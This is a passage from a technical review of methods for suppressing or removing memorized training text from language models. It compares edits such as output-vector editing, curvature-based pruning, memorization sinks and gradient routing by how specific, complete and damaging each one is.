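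The full method therefore chooses positions where it expects the most suppression for the size of the edit. Hakimi and colleagues tested it on 634 passages that OLMo 7B reproduced from its training data. They sampled or searched for 21 outputs per passage and counted it as recoverable if any of these closely matched the original 20-token continuation. They compared the method with REVS, an earlier technique that also edits output vectors:

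| Method | Average edits per passage | Passages still recoverable | Damage to the same tokens in other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-vector editing, at most 5 edits | 5 | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Output-vector editing, at most 20 edits | 19 | 2.1% | 53.3% |
| REVS | 376 | 32.0% | 4.1% |

The last column shows the drawback of targeting a word instead of a passage. An edit that stops the model from producing a word in one text also makes it harder for the model to produce that word in texts where it is correct. General benchmarks did not reveal this effect, since accuracy on them changed by less than half a percentage point after five edits for a single passage.

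The damage also builds up. When Hakimi and colleagues edited 100 passages one after another, with up to five edits each, perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 16.6 to only about 18 after 50 passages, but to an average of 69 after all 100. The final value ranged from 18 to 124 depending on the order of the passages. Accuracy on factual questions fell by 15 percentage points. REVS raised perplexity by about 2 points over all 100 passages, but left 26 percent of them recoverable, compared with 4 percent for Hakimi and colleagues' method.

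The new method's advantage over REVS did not carry over to OLMo 1B, SmolLM 360M and Llama 2 7B, where REVS left fewer passages recoverable. In OLMo 7B, between 84 and 91 percent of the new method's edits were in the last eight layers, close to the output. This concentration in late layers fits suppression better than removal from storage, and Hakimi and colleagues do not claim to have removed the underlying information.

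### Separating memorization by curvature

A memory could also be separable from the rest of a model without being in particular heads or neurons, if it occupied certain directions in weight space that each involve many weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, searched for such directions using the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. In a direction of high curvature, even a small move away from a minimum raises the loss considerably.

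For a single memorized text, curvature tends to be high in the directions that matter for that text. The average curvature over many texts is low in these directions, because each direction matters to only one or a few texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one text and 0 for 999 others has an average of 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for all thousand texts, perhaps because it supports grammar, has an average of 1. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorized texts first.

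Calculating the full curvature of a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC:

1. They ran the model on about 20 million tokens and recorded the inputs to MLP weight matrices and the gradients at their outputs.
2. They found the main directions among the inputs and among the gradients, each with a number that measures its strength.
3. They rewrote each weight matrix as a sum of components, one for every pair of an input direction and a gradient direction. The estimated curvature of a component is the product of the two strengths.
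4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60 percent of the total, and removed the rest.

In OLMo 2 7B, they edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. They compared this edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off. They also tried a simpler edit that ranks the components of a weight matrix by singular value, without using any data, and removes the weakest.

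| Edit | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Weakest components removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The quotations are the more informative test because none of the methods used them to choose what to remove. BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed the kind of text it had trained on, while the curvature edit also worked on new memorized text. This is good evidence that memorized texts have something in common in how they use the weights. But removing the weakest components worked almost as well, so curvature may not be essential for finding what they share. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, which still recited 28 percent of quotations after the curvature edit and 40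 percent after the weakest components were removed.

The edit also weakened some of the model's other abilities. The model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93 to 99 percent on questions where the prompt supplied the source, but only 74 to 86 percent on factual questions without a source and 66 to 74 percent on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy barely fell on common types of facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent on the names of companies' chief executives.

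The edit therefore seems to separate weights used for many texts from weights used for few, and the second group supports more than memorized passages. It is a poor tool for removing one biography because it acts on memorized text in bulk, and it may also remove rare facts that users want the model to know.

### Changing the prompt after removal

A model that no longer completes a passage from one prompt may still complete it from another. Huang and colleagues tested this with the GPT-Neo model that Stoehr and colleagues had studied, using prompts and continuations of 50 tokens. They tried to remove text in three ways: gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the text; sparse fine-tuning, which changes only selected weights; and neuron pruning, which switches off selected neurons.

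For each passage, they then tried about 1,000 altered prompts. Some started later in the passage or ended up to 20 tokens further on, and others replaced one word with a similar one. The table shows the average number of tokens the model reproduced correctly, taking the best result over all altered prompts of each kind:

| Removal method | Original prompt | Different start or end | One word replaced |
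|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

After gradient ascent or sparse fine-tuning, Huang and colleagues could extract 22 percent of the passages in full, and the altered prompts raised that share to 56 percent. Neuron pruning resisted the altered prompts better but often made the model's output repetitive.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because it sets one original prompt against the best of many altered ones, and the longer prompts reveal part of the continuation. But replacing a word reveals none of it, and this alone added 11 or 12 tokens after gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning. The best result is also the relevant one for privacy, since someone trying to extract a text can try many prompts. Gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning had evidently left much of the text in the model.

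None of the newer methods has passed a test this broad. The curvature edit comes closest. When Merullo and colleagues varied where the prompts started and ended, the average match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens out of 48. That is far below the 35 or 36 tokens for gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, although the models and passages differ. Merullo and colleagues did not report a test with replaced words. They do not claim full removal, and they expect that memorized text could resurface after further training.

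Hakimi and colleagues always used the original prompt, but varying how the model generated text was enough to change the ranking of the methods. With greedy decoding, REVS left fewer passages recoverable than output-vector editing with at most five edits (12.6 versus 14.5 percent). With all 21 outputs, it left more (32.0 versus 24.5 percent). Altered prompts might change the ranking again.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used only greedy decoding and unaltered prompts. Longer prompts may recover more. In their tests, the pruned GPT-2 XL still reproduced 8.5 percent of memorized passages with 32-token prompts and 23 percent with 50-token prompts, even though the longer test required 50 correct tokens instead of 32. The two tests used different sets of passages, so prompt length may not be the only cause of the difference.

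### Specificity, completeness and damage

A method that removed a text from storage would affect only that text, leave nothing to recover and preserve the model's other abilities. The methods tested so far fall short in different ways:

| Method | Specificity | What remained | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse fine-tuning | Targets chosen passages | Altered prompts recovered many in full | Some change to other outputs |
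| Switching off neurons | Targets one text, but affects similar ones | About 40 to 50% of the target's tokens | Loss of other memorized text, repetitive output |
| Removing heads | Cannot target a text | 9 to 18% of passages, with 32-token prompts | Little on the benchmarks used, otherwise unknown |
| Output-vector editing | Targets chosen words in a passage | 2 to 25% of passages in OLMo 7B | Same words elsewhere, severe after 100 passages |
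| Removing low-curvature components | Cannot target a text | 3 to 16% of passages in OLMo 2 7B | Arithmetic and rare facts |

The figures for how much remained are not directly comparable, because the models, passages and criteria differ. Much of what remained after switching off neurons may be ordinary prediction, since each test supplied the correct preceding tokens.

Researchers could more easily tell removal from suppression by comparing a model trained on inserted text with a control model that wasn't. After applying the same edit to both, they could measure the likelihood gain, which is how much more likely the text is in the trained model than in the control. If the gain fell to zero for many different prompts, that would be strong evidence of removal. If extraction failed but part of the gain remained, the model would still hold information about the text. The gain could also become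 negative, for instance if the edit made neurons lower the probability of the memorized words. A negative gain could reveal that someone had tried to remove the text.

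## Training models to keep memorized text in separate neurons

To remove a text from a finished model, researchers first have to find where the model stores it. They can avoid this search by choosing some neurons in advance and training the model so that memorized text collects there. They can then remove the text by switching those neurons off.

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) showed that an early version of this idea worked for image classifiers. The method kept some neurons active for all images and gave each image a few extra neurons that were active only when the model trained on that image. Switching off the extra neurons after training cut accuracy on mislabelled photographs from 99 to 3 percent but had little effect on accuracy on correctly labelled ones.

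A mislabelled image is easy to separate from a classifier's general knowledge, because nothing the classifier knows about cats helps it learn that one particular cat is labelled "truck". A memorized story is harder to separate, because it shares its grammar and vocabulary with other stories. *Memorization Sinks* tested this difference on a 344-million-parameter transformer trained on short children's stories. In one version, the model saw 100 ordinary stories 128 times each. In the other, the repeated stories had random tokens attached. With two of the search methods tested by Chang and colleagues, removing the ordinary stories damaged the model more than removing the random tokens did. Experiments with random canaries can therefore make removal look easier than it is for natural text.

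### A repeatable mask for each text

The method in *Memorization Sinks* changes only the MLP layers:

1. Divide the neurons in each layer into shared neurons and sinks. In the main small experiment, 70 percent were shared and 30 percent were sinks.
2. Give each text an identifier. In the larger experiments this is a hash of the document's tokens, so exact copies get the same one.
3. Use the identifier as the seed of a random number generator that picks the text's sinks, here 30 percent of them. This selection is the text's mask, and it is the same for every copy.
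4. Train on the text with the shared neurons and its own sinks active. The other sinks output zero and get no gradient from it.
5. After training, switch off all the sinks.

Suppose a layer has four shared neurons and six sinks, A to F, and each text activates two sinks:

| Text | Shared neurons | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora Sloan's biography | On | On | Off | Off | On | Off | Off |
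| A report on stock options | On | Off | Off | On | On | Off | Off |

Every copy of the biography trains the shared neurons as well as A and D. The report on stock options can interfere with what the biography stored in the shared neurons and D, but not in A. If the model trains on 3,000 other texts before the next copy of the biography, all 3,000 update the shared neurons, but only about 1,000 update A. There are far too few sinks for each text to have its own, so they protect memorized text only partially, by making interference less frequent.

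### Why memory collects in the sinks

Each copy of the biography initially strengthens the model's memory of it in both the shared neurons and the sinks. Between copies, training on other texts overwrites more of that memory in the shared neurons than in the sinks. When the next copy arrives, the sinks already supply much of the prediction, so the error is smaller and training changes the shared neurons less. General patterns such as grammar stay in the shared neurons because other texts keep reinforcing them.

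The researchers trained a model on the same story once every 40 updates. Under standard training, the story's loss kept swinging widely as the model learned and forgot it. With sinks, the swings were smaller late in training and the loss stayed lower.

They also derived bounds for a simplified model. Let m be the score (logit) that a group of neurons contributes to the correct next token of a repeated text. After N updates, k of them on that text,

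m from shared neurons ≤ γk(1 − c_min) − γ(N − k) × s × c_min

m from sinks ≥ γk(1 − c_max) − γ(N − k) × ρ × s × c_max

Here γ is the learning rate, s measures how similar the activations for other texts are to those for the repeated text, and ρ is the share of other texts that activate the repeated text's sinks. The model's probability for any token always lies between c_min and c_max. In each bound, the first term is the contribution added by the copies, and the second is the amount removed by other texts. With k = 100, N = 10,000, s = 0.5, c_min = 0.01, c_max = 0.02 and ρ = 0.3, the shared neurons contribute at most 49.5γ and the sinks at least 68.3γ. If every text activated the sinks (ρ = 1), the second bound would drop to −γ and no longer guarantee a positive contribution.

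The proof covers a single linear layer that starts at zero and is trained on one text per update, with only its output weights changing. It assumes activation vectors of length 1, bounded weights, perpendicular output vectors and no other text with the same next token. The published version defines s as the smallest similarity to any other text, but the bound for the sinks requires the largest, because a more similar text can erase more. The figures in my example are unaffected only if all similarities are equal.

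The guarantee is also weak for text that a model has memorized well. The value of ρ must be below c_min/c_max for the bounds to show that the sinks hold more than the shared neurons. With 1,024 possible tokens and a probability of 0.5 for the memorized one, the paper's formulas put that limit at about 4 in a million. The theorem explains why rarely active neurons should retain more, but only experiments can show whether 30 percent of the sinks is a small enough share to activate.

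### How much memory the sinks removed

In the experiment with 100 repeated stories, the standard model's loss on those stories fell almost to zero. With its sinks switched off, the new model's loss on them was about two thirds that of a model that hadn't memorized them. It also predicted new stories about as well as the standard model, and better than a model trained without the repeated stories, so it had learned something general from them that remained when the sinks were off.

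Removal was incomplete, however. If a model that hadn't memorized the stories had a loss of 1.5 nats per token, the loss after removal would be two thirds of that, or 1.0. The remaining gain of 0.5 nats would be more than 20 times the average effect of one copy in OLMo 2, but ordinary extraction of a 50-token passage would still almost certainly fail. The researchers measured loss and did not test whether adversarial prompts could recover the stories.

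The model saw 128 copies of each story in about 16 million tokens, roughly 3,000 times the density of the most repeated texts in Hubble's smaller corpus.

The researchers then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text plus 5,000 repeated children's stories. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The effect was stronger in a setting with 20 copies, but the paper doesn't give the copy count for the main runs. The models predicted new stories about as well as, or better than, models that had seen each story only once.

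In the small experiment, activating 30 percent of the sinks worked best. Activating 70 percent isolated the stories poorly, as we would expect if there was too much interference in the sinks. General performance dropped more in smaller models than in larger ones.

### Gradient routing

Another approach is to control which weights a text can change. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked or reduced some gradients in the backward pass, depending on the text, and left the forward pass unchanged. In one experiment, they added neurons to a 28-million-parameter model, directed updates from stories about forests and trees mainly to these neurons, and deleted the added neurons after training.

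When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed more of the model's ability to predict such stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. The likely reason is an effect called absorption. Once the added neurons help predict forest stories, they also reduce the error on unlabelled ones, so the other neurons have less to learn from those stories. Sinks similarly reduce what shared neurons learn from repeated text. However, the method also made the model perform worse on other stories.

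*Memorization Sinks* reports a similar problem with a stricter version, in which repeated texts updated only the memorization neurons and all other texts updated only the general ones. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated texts, so the model was worse at predicting new stories even before the memorization neurons were removed. Removing them made it worse still, and the damage grew with training, because the memorization neurons were active for every text and the general neurons had come to depend on them. Masks discourage this dependence because the shared neurons have to work with many different combinations of sinks.

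Later forms of gradient routing also train the model to work without the removable part. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) switch off the removable weights for some of the text the model should keep learning from. They tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent as many. This leakage of Spanish into the remaining weights decreased as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In a separate test, a 254-million-parameter model with biology removed needed about 5 percent more compute to reach the same general performance.

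In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a separate module for each of several subjects, such as virology and nuclear physics. They sometimes let text on these subjects update the shared weights. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as leaving its subject out of training.

These experiments test the removal of whole subjects, so they don't show whether a model can still recite a particular passage. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes the largest application, which trained small modules added to a frozen 32-billion-parameter model. This method can separate what the modules learn, but not text the frozen model had already memorized.

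### Removing one article out of six million

*Memorization Sinks* tested switching off all the sinks at once, and its project page leaves the removal of individual texts to future work. The same researchers took up that problem in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026). They trained a 1-billion-parameter model for seven passes over Wikipedia, with a separate mask for each of about 6 million articles. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article activated 100 of the sinks.

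An article was removed by using the mask of the most similar other article instead of its own. The model then lost most facts that only the removed article contained, but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. These results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two methods that fine-tune a finished model to forget an article damaged its recall of both kinds of fact at similar rates.

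In another test, the seven *Harry Potter* books shared one mask in a model trained mainly on web text. Without that mask, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model trained without them. Recovering the text with adversarial prompts or teaching the model the books again was also about as hard as with the model that had never seen them. By contrast, a standard model that had supposedly forgotten the books relearned them within 10 fine-tuning steps.

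These results are stronger evidence of removal than a failed extraction test, but the text is still in the weights. Anyone with the weights who can apply the original mask can use the text again. Ghosal and colleagues propose permanently setting an article's sinks to zero, but their experiments only withheld masks. Permanent deletion would also affect other articles, because each sink serves about 75,000 of them. Deleting one article's sinks would remove 1.25 percent of all sinks, and deleting the sinks of 100 articles would remove about 72 percent.

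The evidence that sinks preserve general ability is also limited. The Wikipedia model averaged 0.560 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.555 for a standard model. Both models scored close to the 0.5 expected from guessing on one of the benchmarks, Winogrande, so that test could hardly reveal any damage.

### Separable by design, not by default

The sink experiments show that a transformer can store much of what is specific to a text in chosen neurons while still learning general patterns from it. They don't show that ordinary training separates the two. An article's location reflects the researchers' choices rather than a natural division in the model, because they put the sinks in MLP layers and a different random seed would assign the article different sinks. In ordinary Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, by contrast, Eichin and colleagues could block most recall by removing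 a single attention head.

The researchers argue that ordinary training mixes memorization with general abilities. They prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent doesn't store a repeated text in a separate direction if the network can store it with smaller weights by reusing directions that support general prediction. This is a reason to expect mixing, but in a large model, reusing those directions may not allow smaller weights for every text.

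Some separation could still arise without masks. Neurons that respond to few texts are also subject to less interference, and curvature experiments by Merullo and colleagues suggest that memorized text depends more on weights used for few texts. Researchers would need to test ordinary models to find out whether this is enough to remove one passage cleanly. Models with sinks could also serve as test cases for search methods, like Chang and colleagues' INJ test.

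### Near-copies and larger models

A hash identifies exact copies but not near-copies. Changing one word gives a document a new hash and therefore a new mask. Only the shared neurons are then certain to be active for every version, so they may store the wording. The goldfish loss has a similar weakness.

The researchers simulated this problem by giving repeated stories a wrong identifier some of the time. Isolation still worked when 10 percent of identifiers were wrong, but was much weaker at 50 percent. An ordinary corpus can reach 50 percent. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* reports that 10 percent of sequences with 32 exact copies in the Pile have more than 32 near-copies. For those sequences, if every near-copy had its own mask, more than half of the presentations would use a different mask from the exact copies.

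Grouping texts by title or topic, as Ghosal and colleagues did, avoids some of these errors, but developers must anticipate what they may have to remove. A mask for each web page would not help much with a home address that appears on hundreds of pages. A mask for each book would leave widely quoted passages in the shared neurons, because other documents reinforce those passages. Ghosal and colleagues describe handling removal requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

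Model size may be less of an obstacle, since isolation worked at least as well in the larger models tested. But the sink models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the longest run covered about 32 billion tokens, less than a third of Hubble's smaller corpus. No one appears to have published an independent replication. It is also unknown whether the separation survives post-training, which updates the shared neurons again and may use text without a mask.
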